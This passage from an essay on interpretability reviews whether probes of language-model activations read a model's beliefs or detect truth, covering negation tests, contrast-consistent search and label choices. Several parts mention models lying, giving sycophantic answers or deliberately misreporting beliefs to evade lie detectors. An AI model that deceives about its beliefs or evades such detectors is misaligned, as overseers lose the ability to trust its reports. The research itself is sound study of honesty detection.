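Nobody can observe $b$ directly. Researchers can measure the accuracy of the model's answers, $b'$, but an answer may not express a belief. Suppose the model has a yes-or-no belief about every statement, and a share $e$ of its answers differ from what it believes. Then $b$ and $b'$ can differ by at most $e$, and it follows that

$$m + e \;\ge\; |a - b'|.$$

If the probe is 97% accurate and the answers are 85% accurate, misread and misreported beliefs must together make up at least 12% of cases. The probe might misread 12% of the beliefs. It might also read every belief correctly, if the model's beliefs are 97% accurate and its answers misreport 12% of them. As in Sting's case, the gap alone can't show which of these is true.

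There is some evidence about how well answers express beliefs. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 for the probability that a patient had a certain condition. In a separate conversation, they asked the model to diagnose the patient or defer. If the stated probability fully expressed the model's belief, its decision should not help predict who was ill among patients with the same stated probability. The decision did help in all 16 combinations of model and dataset. Taking it into account reduced the error in predicting illness by an average of 5% to 6% for GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, and 15% for Llama 4.

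These discrepancies are fairly small for the stronger models. Smolin and Wilder found that, for the best models they tested, a single stated probability gave over 90% of the predictive performance of all the model's other responses combined. A capable model's answers seem a reasonable stand-in for its beliefs when it has no reason to mislead. But Yamin and colleagues acknowledge that their tests wouldn't catch a sophisticated model that deliberately misreported its beliefs.

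A wrong answer might also express no belief at all. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2025) argues that a model may have too little support for either a statement or its negation. For example, it may never have encountered the city of Bissau, and so have no view on whether Bissau is in Congo. Suppose a model has no view on 300 of 1,000 statements, guesses on those, and gets half of them right. If its other answers are all correct, it scores 85% without having any false beliefs. A perfect probe would then match every belief the model has, so the argument's first premise would fail. The probe would still be misleading, because it would give verdicts on 300 statements about which the model has no belief.

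This may be common. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, sorted LLaMA-3-8B's wrong answers by how much they depended on what the model associates with the subject of the question, which they measured by blocking attention from the subject's name and seeing how much the output changed. An answer such as "Chicago" for Barack Obama's birthplace draws on a strong association, since Obama lived there, while "Portland" for an obscure person doesn't. Of 8,787 wrong answers, only 16% depended on the subject more than the average correct answer did. That figure probably understates the number of false beliefs, because many correct answers must also fall below that average. But not every wrong answer is a false belief. Repeating a question helps to separate the two, and Chalmers suggests that where a model's verdict varies with the prompt, the model may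 be "in-between believing".

### Evidence held and conclusions drawn

The activations that a perfect probe reads might contain only evidence for the truth, so the probe's accuracy would not show that the model believed the truth all along and failed to express it. A model holds evidence for a conclusion if the conclusion follows from information in its activations. It has drawn the conclusion only if it also has a state that represents the conclusion and that it can use in answering and reasoning. In the vault case, the predictor held evidence that a thief had swapped the diamond for a lighter copy, but it never concluded that the diamond was gone.

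A linear probe can compute some answers that the model does not. Suppose a model processes the statement "Michael Faraday was born before Ada Lovelace", and two numbers in its activations record their birth years, so that $h = (1791, 1815)$. The model rejects the statement without comparing the years. A probe trained on many such statements with ground-truth labels could learn the weights $w = (-1, 1)$. Its score would be $1815 - 1791 = 24$, which is positive, so it would output "true". The subtraction happens in the probe, which learned it from the labels. Yamin and colleagues similarly worry that supervised labels add outside information, which makes it harder to interpret a probe's output as the model's belief.

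An intervention could show whether the model or the probe did the subtraction. Pushing the activation 15 units against the probe's weights changes it to $(1806, 1800)$ and the probe's output to "false". If the model then gives 1806 as Faraday's birth year, the intervention has changed the evidence. If the model still gives the right years but changes its answer about who was born first, the probe was probably reading a conclusion the model had computed.

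A researcher could also train a second probe on a comparison the model has no reason to compute, such as whether one person was born more than 17 years before another. If the second probe does as well as the first, the first probe's success is weak evidence that the model had compared the birth years. The second probe's success wouldn't show that the model hadn't compared them, since the activations could contain both the years and the result of the comparison.

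A probe trained on truth labels doesn't always infer the truth independently of the model. Yang and Jia's probes often scored a model's wrong answer as correct, even though the model could refute it in a separate conversation. Chalmers's distinction between dispositional beliefs, which a network stores in its weights, and occurrent beliefs, which are active at a given moment, suggests why. For an answer that depended on Hillary Clinton's birthplace, the birthplace may have been in the weights but not in the activations that the probe read, so the probe couldn't use it. When Yang and Jia pushed the activations toward "incorrect", the models often went on to state facts such as the person's birthplace. On one dataset, Llama 3.1 8B stopped immediately after its answer in 74% of cases without the push and in fewer than 1% with it.

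### Degrees of belief

The bound treats a belief as a yes or a no, but a model may be 80% confident in a statement. Suppose it is 80% confident in each of 100 statements, and 80 of them are true. The model's confidence matches the share of statements that are true, and it has no firm false beliefs. A probe that read this confidence would give all 100 statements the same score, so its AUROC would be 0.5. A probe that gave the 80 true statements higher scores would be using information that the model's confidence doesn't reflect.

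The argument about perfect probes therefore holds in a more general form. Among statements in which the model is equally confident, a belief reader's score should not help predict which are true. Yamin and colleagues applied this test to decisions, and here the probe's score takes the decision's place.

The test needs a good measure of the model's confidence. If the stated probability only roughly matches the model's actual confidence, a probe's scores could seem more accurate than that confidence. The model's confidence may also change as it reasons. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about the same case several times and found that about half of the variation in their stated probabilities depended on which piece of reasoning came before. A researcher should therefore measure the stated probability and the probe's score after the same text.

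The probe's score is not necessarily a degree of belief either. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad point out that a score of 0.5 could mean that the model is uncertain or that the probe can't classify the input.

### Questions without errors

On easy questions, the model may have no false beliefs for the probe to misread. If the model and the probe are both always right, the bound on misreadings is zero, and kappa is undefined because its formula divides zero by zero. We would expect a perfect score on such questions from either a belief reader or a truth detector.

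Small test sets cause the same problem. If 1% of a model's beliefs are false, a random sample of 100 statements has a 37% chance of including none of them, and a perfect belief reader would then get a perfect score. With 500 statements, the chance is below 1%.

This also removes an apparent conflict with the accuracy condition, which covers only questions where the model should have true beliefs. Near-perfect accuracy on those questions supports treating the state as a belief, and it counts against doing so only on questions where there is independent reason to think the model is wrong. Herrmann and Levinstein allow for test sets of such questions, but expect them to be unusual for highly capable models.

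### Findings that would favour each reading

A truth detector and a probe that draws its own conclusions can give the same outputs, since both can be right where the model is wrong. To tell them apart, we have to know where the answer comes from. A truth detector reads a signal already in the model that marks statements as true, although the model doesn't use that signal to form its beliefs. The other kind of probe produces the signal itself by combining the evidence.

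| Test | Truth detector | Belief reader | Probe that draws its own conclusions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statements the model believes wrongly, with contrary evidence in its activations | Right | Repeats the mistake | Right |
| Statements in which the model is equally confident | True ones score higher | No difference | True ones score higher |
| Subjects that were not in the probe's training data | Still follows the facts | Still follows the model | Often fails, because the evidence takes a different form |
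| Pushing activations along the probe's direction | Little change in what the model concludes | Conclusions change, but the model reports the same evidence | The model reports different evidence, or nothing changes |

No probe can reliably detect a false belief when the activations contain no evidence against it, as with the perfect copy of the diamond. If a probe detected such a belief, either the researcher had overlooked some evidence or the probe was right by chance.

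Results from Cheang and colleagues illustrate the top row of the table. Existing detection methods reached an AUROC of only 0.48 to 0.69 on LLaMA's wrong answers that drew on strong associations, against 0.86 to 0.93 on its other wrong answers. A truth detector should flag both kinds of error, but a belief reader should not flag the first kind if the model sincerely takes Obama to have been born in Chicago. A single pooled score would hide the gap between the two kinds. If the AUROC were 0.6 on the associated errors and 0.9 on the others, the pooled AUROC would be about 0.85, because the others are much more numerous.

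Cheang and colleagues conclude that the internal states reflect whether the model is recalling something, which is different from belief. A familiar falsehood that the model firmly rejects would distinguish the two, since a probe for recall might score it high while a probe for belief would score it low. If the falsehood reads naturally, it would also help test Sturgeon and colleagues' worry that their probes track how likely a statement is.

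The correct interpretation of a probe may also vary by subject. The same probe could read the model's beliefs about where cities are but do its own subtraction for birth years, so researchers should run these tests separately for each subject.

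## Experiments with probes trained on known truths

Most studies train probes on ground-truth labels and assume that the model believes the truth about the chosen statements. The most direct method would be to train on labels of which statements the model accepts, but a researcher who could already collect those labels reliably would have much less need for a probe. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, point out that the statements must be ones the model could know or infer from its training data, and that people must be able to label them unambiguously.

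Training a probe on known truths to find out what a model believes is circular, because the labels are right as belief labels only if the researcher has already guessed the model's beliefs correctly. The guess is safe for a statement like "Paris is in France", but safe guesses don't determine which kind of probe the training produces.

### What ground-truth labels reward

Suppose a researcher trains a probe on 1,000 statements and the model is wrong about 100 of them. A belief reader will disagree with the ground-truth labels on those 100, and training will penalise it. If the errors are spread evenly, the lowest average loss a belief reader can reach is 0.47 bits, by scoring statements the model accepts at 0.9 and those it rejects at 0.1. A truth detector's loss could be close to zero. So if the activations contain any signal that marks the 100 statements as exceptions, training will pull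 the probe toward that signal and away from the model's beliefs.

If there is no such signal, the 100 labels act as noise. The probe may still find the belief direction, since the matching labels outnumber the others nine to one, but it could also memorise the exceptions. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) uses vectors of 4,096 numbers from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. With that many dimensions, a linear probe can separate 1,000 points under any labels unless the points line up in some special way, so only its score on new statements is informative.

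A held-out set of 300 statements would include about 30 that the model gets wrong. A probe that perfectly detected the model's beliefs would score 90% on this set, while one that perfectly detected truth would score 100%.

Suppose the researcher keeps only well-known facts, which leaves 700 statements, and the model is wrong about seven. The labels then match the model's beliefs 99% of the time, so training barely penalises a probe for tracking belief instead of truth. But a held-out set of 210 statements would include only about two of the model's errors, so a flawless belief probe and a flawless truth probe would differ in score by about one percentage point. A real probe's score of about 97% would vary by about as much depending on which statements happened to be in the test set.

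Filtering therefore improves the training labels but removes most of the evidence about what the probe has learned. The 300 discarded statements include 93 of the model's 100 errors. These statements would make a much better test set if the researcher had another way to find out what the model believes about them.

Researchers who train probes on well-known facts hope that the probes will still track the model's beliefs where those beliefs are false. Herrmann and Levinstein give this kind of extension as a reason for requiring uniformity, one of their four criteria for belief. If one decoding method works across subjects, researchers can use it where they know neither the right answer nor the model's view. But truth is also uniform across subjects, so a probe trained on facts about cities could work perfectly on chemistry and still be detecting truth rather than the model's beliefs.

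### Azaria and Mitchell's probes and the negation test

In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (2023), Azaria and Mitchell tested whether a probe would work on subjects it wasn't trained on. As Levinstein and Herrmann describe the experiment, they collected 6,084 statements about animals, cities, companies, chemical elements, scientific facts and inventions, such as "Scandium has the atomic number of 21" (true) and "The hyena has a freshwater habitat" (false). Their probes were small neural networks that read the activations of OPT-6.7b, an early open model from Facebook. They trained each probe on five subjects and tested it on the sixth, where a probe that had learned only facts about its training subjects would fail. The probes did fairly well on the subjects left out of training.

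Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt the probes for a larger model, LLaMA 30b, and also got good results, including 81% to 83% accuracy on scientific facts. Then they negated the test statements, changing "The earth orbits the sun" to "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". They trained new probes on more data, which included the original versions of the negated test statements and 550 labelled negations about companies.

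| Layer read | Scientific facts | Negated facts | Negated facts, after the extra training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last | 82.6% | 40.8% | 52.6% |
| Fourth from last | 82.1% | 37.3% | 56.8% |
| Eighth from last | 81.0% | 37.3% | 60.1% |

The first set of probes scored 37% to 41% on the negated statements, which is worse than guessing because about half of those statements were true. A probe that ignored the word "not" would be right about a negation exactly when it was wrong about the original, or roughly 18% of the time. A probe that responded to truth in both kinds of sentence would stay near 82%. The measured scores are closer to 18%.

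Levinstein and Herrmann conclude that the probes had probably learned some property that accompanied truth in the training sentences. Their candidates include "true and contains no negation", "true and commonly believed" and "accepted by the scientific community". Adding negated sentences to the training data can rule out the first, but the others are harder to rule out. Researchers can label a statement confidently only if people agree about it, so they can't easily include disputed truths. Even Azaria and Mitchell's carefully made set contains the statement that humans have five senses, which isn't clearly true.

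The negation test is also weakened by its use of ground-truth labels. If LLaMA 30b misjudged statements containing "not", a probe that read its beliefs correctly would reproduce those errors and get a low score. The researchers could check this by asking the model about the negated statements. But for this to explain the result, the model would have to be wrong about negations more often than right, so a faulty probe is more likely.

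A probe that passed the negation test could still misreport the model's beliefs. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine someone who forecasts share prices by predicting the opposite of what an uncle says, because the uncle is always wrong. These forecasts are accurate and depend entirely on the uncle's opinions, but the uncle doesn't believe them, and he buys shares according to his own forecasts. Similarly, a probe trained on ground-truth labels scores better if it reverses the model's verdict wherever that verdict is predictably wrong.

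### Truth and sentence polarity

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, in *Truth is Universal* (2024), explained the failure on negations by a sentence's polarity, which is whether it is affirmative or negated. They found two directions that matter. A general direction $t_G$ separates true statements from false ones whatever their polarity. A second direction $t_P$ also separates them, but it points the opposite way for negated sentences. In a simplified form, the activation is

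$$h = \mu + \tau\, t_G + \tau p\, t_P,$$

where $\mu$ is the average activation, $\tau$ is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and $p$ is 1 for an affirmative sentence and −1 for a negated one.

A probe trained only on affirmative sentences could misclassify negated ones. Suppose that $\mu$ is zero, $t_G = (1, 0)$ and $t_P = (0, 2)$. A true affirmative sentence then has the activation $(1, 2)$ and a false one has $(-1, -2)$. The probe could learn the weights $w = (1, 2)$, which give these sentences scores of 5 and −5. But a true negated sentence, with the activation $(1, -2)$, would score $1 - 4 = -3$. The probe would misclassify every negated sentence despite classifying all the affirmative ones correctly. Training on both kinds would favour the weights $(1, 0)$, which classify all four cases correctly.

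Bürger and colleagues built a probe that learns the general direction from both affirmative and negated sentences. It classified about 95% of simple statements correctly. They also tested it on scenarios in which the model itself lies. The accuracy reported for these scenarios depends on the version, with 82% in their conference abstract and 95% in a forum summary of *Truth is Universal*, which gives 79% for an ordinary linear probe.

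This answers the negation problem well, but it doesn't address false beliefs. Bürger and colleagues define a lie as a false statement the model knowingly makes, so in these scenarios the model's belief and the truth coincide. *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats* (2025) uses false statements as an approximation to lies, an approximation that would also count an honest mistake as a lie. It is also uncertain whether the general direction is a single feature. A commenter on the forum summary suggested that it might combine narrower features, some of which could flip on French text, for example. The reply acknowledged that this was possible, because nobody can test every kind of text.

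Poulis and colleagues found that the answer also depends on the layer. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a probe trained on sentences like "The city of Paris is in France" was almost perfect on other such sentences from layer 4 onward. On the negated versions, the same probe had an AUROC near 0 in layers 4 to 10, meaning it ranked nearly every false negation above every true one. At layer 7, the polarity-dependent direction explained about 38% of the variation related to truth, and the general direction about 10%. The two were about equal at layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied, and the general direction was dominant by the middle layers. Similarly, if $t_P$ shrinks to $(0, 0.5)$ in the example above, a probe trained only on affirmative sentences gets the negated ones right too.

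A high probe score at an early layer is therefore weak evidence that the model has worked out the truth by then. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) concludes from Bürger and colleagues' probes that the model determines a statement's truth in its early to middle layers. But at layer 7, a probe can score nearly perfectly on affirmative sentences while the general truth direction is still weak.

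Polarity may not fully explain Levinstein and Herrmann's results either. They probed the last few layers of LLaMA 30b, but in the newer Llama model the inversion disappeared well before the last layers. Their statements were also more varied than sentences about cities, and their probes were nonlinear.

### Transfer to other subjects and harder questions

Poulis and colleagues also tested statements that require more than recalling a fact. Some required counting, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund." A probe trained on lists of two cities had an AUROC of only 0.57 on lists of five, although a probe trained on lists of five reached 0.82. A probe trained on sums with two operations stayed below 0.65 on sums with three, yet a probe trained on single operations, such as "37 + 15 = 52", reached 0.96 on statements about cities. Putting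 "Is the following correct?" before each statement also made the directions for simple facts about cities almost perpendicular to the ones found without the question.

These failures are hard to interpret as evidence about belief, because Poulis and colleagues define truth as agreement with the correct label and do not analyse the models' own answers. If a model is right about only 60% of three-step sums, a probe that read its beliefs perfectly would also score 60%. Poulis and colleagues argue that the failure on five-city lists can't be due to the model's lack of ability, because another probe can decode the answer. But that probe's success shows only that the model's activations contain useful information about the count. The model may not have finished counting, or may have counted wrongly.

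*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) found more transfer when it tested probes on definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical truths. The probes worked well across most of these domains, but not on sycophantic lies, in which a model tells users what they want to hear. Training on all the domains together restored good performance, but the resulting general directions influenced the model's behaviour less than domain-specific directions did. One explanation is that the model relies on several narrower signals, which the probe combines. The general direction would then be a useful summary of the model's verdicts, but not the state that the model uses.

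*The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) found that probes for three small models transferred among three sets of factual questions but generally failed on other kinds of task. By contrast, *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found that probes trained on simple facts for Llama-3.1-8B generally had a higher AUROC on MMLU, a large set of exam questions, than probes trained on 70% of MMLU itself.

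The labels may be part of the reason. A model of this size gets many exam questions wrong, so ground-truth labels match its beliefs less often on MMLU than on simple facts. If the activations contain no readable information about the truth beyond what the model believes, the mismatched labels only add noise. Differences in wording or in the amount of training data could also explain the result. A researcher could test whether the labels matter by training another probe on only the MMLU questions the model reliably gets right. If it performed as well as the probes trained on simple facts, even with the amount of data held equal, the mismatched labels would be the likely cause.

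### Statements the model has no view about

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad object to using ground-truth labels to represent what a model knows. The labels reflect people's understanding of the world, and the model might label the same statements differently. They argue that where the two differ, a probe captures the researchers' labelling choices instead of the model's own judgments.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also tested probes on statements about which the model can have no view. They wrote statements with invented names, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate" and "Alostat is indicated for the treatment of candigemia". They mixed these with real statements about cities, medicines and word meanings, and ran probes on 16 open models with about 3 to 14 billion parameters. The ordinary probes often confidently classified the invented statements as true or false, even though they had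 the option to abstain. In a case study, such probes also classified text as true or false partway through a sentence, at words like "the" and "city", before there was any claim to assess.

Their own probe has separate detectors for "true", "false" and "neither", and it uses every token instead of only the last. It classified statements more accurately and generalized better across the three subjects. The directions for "true" and "false" were not exact opposites, which is some evidence that rejecting a statement differs from merely failing to accept it.

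However, the new probe still gets its "true" and "false" labels from reference works. One example with the label "true" is "PR-104 is indicated for the treatment of tumors", and a model with three billion parameters may well have no view about PR-104. The training data would then teach the probe to answer "true" where the correct belief label is "neither". The probe's statistical guarantee has the same limitation. It uses conformal prediction, a method that outputs a set of possible labels $C(x)$ for each statement $x$ such that

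$$P(y \in C(x)) \ge 1 - \alpha,$$

where $y$ is the ground-truth label and $\alpha$ is the error rate that the researcher will tolerate. With $\alpha = 0.1$, at least 90% of the sets contain the experimenter's label. If the model's own verdict differs from that label on 10% of statements, the share of sets that contain the model's verdict could be as low as 80%.

The invented names may also be too easy to recognise. A detector for "neither" could respond to strange words and so miss cases in which the model knows all the words but has no view. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad acknowledge that researchers should check their results on more natural examples. A good test would use statements about real towns on which the model keeps changing its answer. If the detector also marked these "neither", it would more likely be detecting the absence of a belief.

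### An experiment on all four criteria

In *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, Mendozza and Søgaard (2026) tested language models against all four of Herrmann and Levinstein's criteria. They trained linear probes on the main activation vectors and on the outputs of single attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. Large models did well on accuracy. Pushing activations along the probes' directions reliably changed what the models did, which is evidence of use. Coherence was moderate, and training on varied data produced directions that were consistent across subjects. Results were especially encouraging for single attention heads. Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that language models can have attitudes to propositions on some standard accounts of belief, such as minimal functionalism, which identifies a belief by the role it plays.

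The accuracy result doesn't show whether the probe tracks belief or truth, because a flawless truth detector would do at least as well as a flawless belief reader. The coherence and uniformity results don't show this either. Facts are consistent with one another, and a flawless truth detector would track them equally well in every subject, so it would pass both tests perfectly. A belief reader would score lower on coherence whenever the model's beliefs conflicted, as they may have in the platypus example. A moderate coherence score could therefore come from errors in the probe or from real inconsistencies in the model's beliefs.

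The result on use is the most relevant of the four. It is evidence against the possibility that the probes read a signal the model doesn't use. It would be stronger evidence about belief if the experiment focused on the model's misconceptions and tested whether lowering their scores changed the conclusions the model draws from them.

### Labels from the model's own answers

Another option is to ask the model and use its stable answers as belief labels. In the example with 1,000 statements, if those answers expressed the model's beliefs, a belief reader would match all 1,000 labels and a truth detector only 900, so training would favor the belief reader instead.

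*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* comes close to this approach. It defines a model's default belief as the view that its ordinary assistant persona states consistently when it has no incentive to lie. The researchers sampled five answers to each question to find this belief, then discarded every question on which the assistant disagreed with the ground truth. Each remaining "default belief" label is therefore identical to the ground-truth label.

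This doesn't undermine the study's main comparison, which is between the assistant and characters such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. The researchers inserted both correct and incorrect answers after the instruction to play a character, so that a probe couldn't succeed by recognising the instruction. In Llama 3.3 70B, an existing probe trained on plain true and false statements had an AUROC of 0.61 on these answers. A new probe, whose training data included correct answers given against instructions, reached 0.98. That is good evidence that the new probe doesn't simply follow the character. But it doesn't show whether the probe follows the assistant's beliefs or the facts, which only the discarded questions could have shown.

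Suppose a researcher kept the questions the model gets wrong. Asked 1,000 questions five times each, the model might give the same answer every time to 880, and be wrong on 60 of those. The researcher could train a probe on half of the 880, using the model's answers as labels, and test it on the other half, which would include about 30 of the errors. On those 30, a probe that tracks the model's beliefs would match its wrong answers, while a probe that tracks truth would contradict them all. The researcher should report the score on those 30 separately, because even a perfect truth-tracking probe would match about 93% of the model's answers across all 440 test questions.

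Some of the stable errors might not be beliefs, however. If a model has no view and picks yes or no at random, the chance that five answers agree is

$$2 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^5 = \tfrac{1}{16}.$$

In the example, 120 of the 1,000 questions get mixed answers. If all of those come from guessing, the model guessed on about 128 questions, and its answers to about eight of them look stable by chance. Half of those eight would be wrong, so guessing would account for only about four of the 60 stable errors. With ten samples per question, the expected number of guessed questions that look stable falls below one.

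Sampling more answers doesn't help if the model simply prefers one of them, and it could make that preference look like a firm belief. The small model that Villuri and colleagues studied answered YES to every conclusion, valid or not. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad found that Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct chose "false" too often when they asked it directly. Asking about each statement and its negation would reveal many of these cases. If a model answers "yes" to both, neither answer is usable as a belief label.

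The probe may also learn to predict what the model will say, whether or not the answer expresses a belief. The model that called Sting a police officer would supply the label "true" for that statement, even if its "yes" was only a quirk of how it produces answers. A researcher could reduce this risk by keeping a wrong answer only if the model also reasons from it on related questions, a check that Sturgeon and colleagues ran on outdated scientific claims. Keeping only these answers would leave fewer errors, but each would be more likely to express a false belief.

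## Experiments with probes trained without truth labels

Training a probe on ground-truth labels to find out what a model believes is circular, and it is impossible for questions that people can't answer. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, point out that ordinary training of language models has a similar weakness. A model trained to imitate people may repeat their misconceptions, and one trained to please human raters may make errors that the raters can't detect. Their method, contrast-consistent search, trains a probe using neither truth labels nor the model's own answers. This makes it attractive for studying belief, because training without truth labels doesn't penalise the probe for reporting a false belief.

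### How contrast-consistent search works

The method relies on the fact that "Yes" and "No" can't both be the right answer to a clear question. It has four steps:

1. Write each question twice, once with each answer, as in "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". Nobody has to know which is right.
2. Run both versions through the model and record the activations.
3. Normalise the activations. The most obvious difference between the two versions is the last word, so subtract the average "Yes" vector from every "Yes" vector, and the average "No" vector from every "No" vector.
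4. Train a linear probe that gives each version a probability of being true, $p^+$ for "Yes" and $p^-$ for "No".

Training minimises the average over all pairs of

$$L = \left[p^+ - (1 - p^-)\right]^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2.$$

The first term, the consistency loss, is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve this by always outputting 0.5, so the second term, the confidence loss, penalises a pair unless at least one probability is close to zero.

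Suppose the question is whether people use only a tenth of their brains, and the probe gives 0.9 to "Yes" and 0.2 to "No". The consistency loss is $(0.9 - 0.8)^2 = 0.01$ and the confidence loss is $0.2^2 = 0.04$, for a total of 0.05. A probe that gave 0.5 to both answers would have a loss of 0.25, but one that gave 0.2 to "Yes" and 0.9 to "No" would also have a loss of 0.05. So if the model accepts this misconception, training penalises a probe that matches the model's belief and one that matches the truth equally.

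Because of the same symmetry, training can't determine which end of the probe's direction stands for "true". Burns and colleagues suggest a way to find out without labels. If two statements fall at opposite ends, one should be true and the other false, so a sentence that asserts both should fall at the false end. But in their evaluations, they scored each test set both ways and kept the higher accuracy.

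### Accuracy against the models' direct answers

Burns and colleagues tested contrast-consistent search on ten datasets, including film reviews, news topics and common-sense questions. Averaged over five models, direct answers were 62.8% accurate, or 67.2% after the researchers moved the cut-off so that each answer came up half the time. Contrast-consistent search reached 71.2%, and a probe trained on truth labels reached 83.7%. The models, which include GPT-J, are now old, but the result showed that a probe trained without labels could be more accurate than a model's own answers.

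Another experiment by Burns and colleagues seems more relevant to belief. They put absurd answers, such as that the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon, before each question. The accuracy of the direct answers from UnifiedQA, a question-answering model, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's accuracy rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%. We would expect this if the absurd answers changed the model's output but not its beliefs. However, correct answers in the same position had a similar effect, so accuracy may have fallen because the added text was unfamiliar rather than because it was false. Most of the other models were hardly affected.

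### Why arbitrary features fit the loss

Burns and colleagues argued that few features other than truth would be consistent in the way their loss requires. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that any yes-or-no feature of the questions can be. Let $f$ be 1 if a question has an even number of words and 0 if it has an odd number. Now take a probe with $p^+ = f$ and $p^- = 1 - f$. Its loss is

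$$\left[f - (1 - (1 - f))\right]^2 + \min(f, 1 - f)^2 = 0 + 0,$$

because either $f$ or $1 - f$ is always 0. No probe can do better, yet this one only counts words.

A second theorem covers probes that give probabilities between 0 and 1. For any probe and any set of questions, replacing both probabilities for each question with 1 minus their values reverses the probe's answers but leaves the loss unchanged. This holds for a corrected version of the loss, because the original slightly favours low probabilities.

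The theorems don't show that training would ever produce such a probe. A linear probe can only use features represented along a direction in the activations, and a model may have no direction for whether the number of words is even. But the theorems do show that a low loss is no evidence that a probe has found truth or belief. Which feature the probe learns depends on what is prominent in the activations.

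### Distractors and other people's opinions

Farquhar and colleagues gave Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, film reviews to classify as positive or negative, and added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. Accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, and in many training runs contrast-consistent search predicted perfectly which word had been added. Two simpler methods, which look for the main direction or the main clusters in the activations, also detected the random words.

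Farquhar and colleagues then replaced the random words with an opinion, such as "Alice thinks it is positive", and the probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. They note that the probes might only have detected whether the word "positive" or "negative" in Alice's opinion matched the one at the end of the prompt, so the result doesn't establish that the probes had found a representation of Alice's beliefs.

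A third experiment is harder to explain by matching words. Alice correctly sorted example texts by topic, except those about companies, which she always misclassified because she disliked capitalism. The model then saw a new text on which she had given no opinion. For texts about companies, almost half of the probes gave the answer Alice would have given, and most of the rest gave the right one. These probes differed only in their random starting values. Since the two groups gave opposite answers, they can't both have been reading the model's belief about the topic. The first group may have read what the model expected Alice to say, much as the human simulator reports what a person would conclude.

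Farquhar and colleagues expect more demanding consistency tests to have the same problem, because representing the beliefs of political groups, famous people and believers in various superstitions helps a model predict internet text. Those beliefs will also pass the tests if they are consistent. This is a good argument against identifying belief by coherence alone. Herrmann and Levinstein also require that the model use a state to work out its output, and a model that isn't imitating Alice presumably doesn't use her opinion about companies that way.

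Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, found similar failures with features more natural than randomly inserted words like "banana" and "shed". In one test, they used political claims from a fact-checking website, where a claim's political leaning was unrelated to its accuracy. Even when the prompt asked Llama 3.1 8B whether a claim was factually correct, nearly every method sorted the claims by political leaning rather than accuracy. In another test, a character endorsed one of two solutions to a maths problem, chosen at random. Most methods lost more than ten percentage points of accuracy, but usually less than five when the distraction was extra punctuation.

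*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) attributes such failures to an unstated assumption that knowledge is the most prominent feature left once normalisation has removed the effect of "Yes" and "No". It proposes grouping similar pairs and normalising each group separately. Canavan and colleagues tried this in some of their experiments, and it didn't change their conclusions.

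### Where truth labels return

In *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, Vicidomini (2026) specifies where labels enter a similar method. It uses pairs such as "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet", takes the difference $d_i$ between the two activation vectors in each pair, and finds the direction along which these differences are largest overall. That direction depends only on

$$\sum_i d_i d_i^{\top}.$$

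Switching which sentence counts as true changes $d_i$ to $-d_i$, but the two minus signs cancel, so scrambling all the labels gives the same direction. The method still relies on known answers in three ways. The person writing the pairs must know the facts, the labels are used once to choose the direction's sign, and the final score compares the probe with the labels. Contrast-consistent search avoids only the first, because its pairs can be written without knowing the answers.

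Choosing a probe's sign by accuracy can reverse a correct reading of a model's beliefs. Suppose a model has false beliefs about 56 of 100 trick questions. A probe that read its beliefs perfectly would match the ground-truth labels on only 44. With the sign flipped, it would match 56, so the researcher would keep the flipped version, which misreports every belief. The label-free test with combined sentences would avoid this problem if the model handled "and" correctly.

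Labels can also affect the choice of layer. Canavan and colleagues probed the layer where contrast-consistent search did best on ordinary maths problems. More generally, a researcher who tries 20 versions of a method and keeps the most accurate one is selecting for truth, even if none of them was trained with labels.

Burns and colleagues scored their probes by accuracy, which is the right measure for their goal of answering questions correctly. But they also describe their method as a search for a model's implicit "beliefs" or "knowledge", and scoring by accuracy counts a faithful report of a false belief as a failure. Their probes were 12.5 percentage points less accurate than probes trained on labels. Some of that gap could come from the probes' errors and some from false beliefs that the probes reported correctly.

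Vicidomini's results have the same ambiguity. On 45 pairs of common facts that Qwen2.5-1.5B could reproduce, the label-free direction had an AUROC of 0.938. On 250 pairs of more obscure facts, its AUROC was 0.792, and the model completed only 32% of a sample of those facts correctly. Vicidomini concludes that the truth signal is weaker and more spread out when the model doesn't know a fact, but false beliefs could also explain the lower score.

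Critics of these methods also rely on truth labels. Farquhar and colleagues found that probes for Chinchilla were more accurate on TruthfulQA when the prompt said to interpret questions literally, and argue that this instruction shouldn't affect a method that detects knowledge. The low accuracy without the instruction is weak evidence about belief, since the model may hold the misconceptions that TruthfulQA asks about. The change in accuracy is better evidence, though the instruction may have changed how the model understood the questions.

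Canavan and colleagues similarly count a method as overconfident when it gives firm scores to political value judgments, which have no agreed answer. But a model could accept such a judgment, and a method for reading beliefs should then report that it does.

### What newer methods offer as evidence

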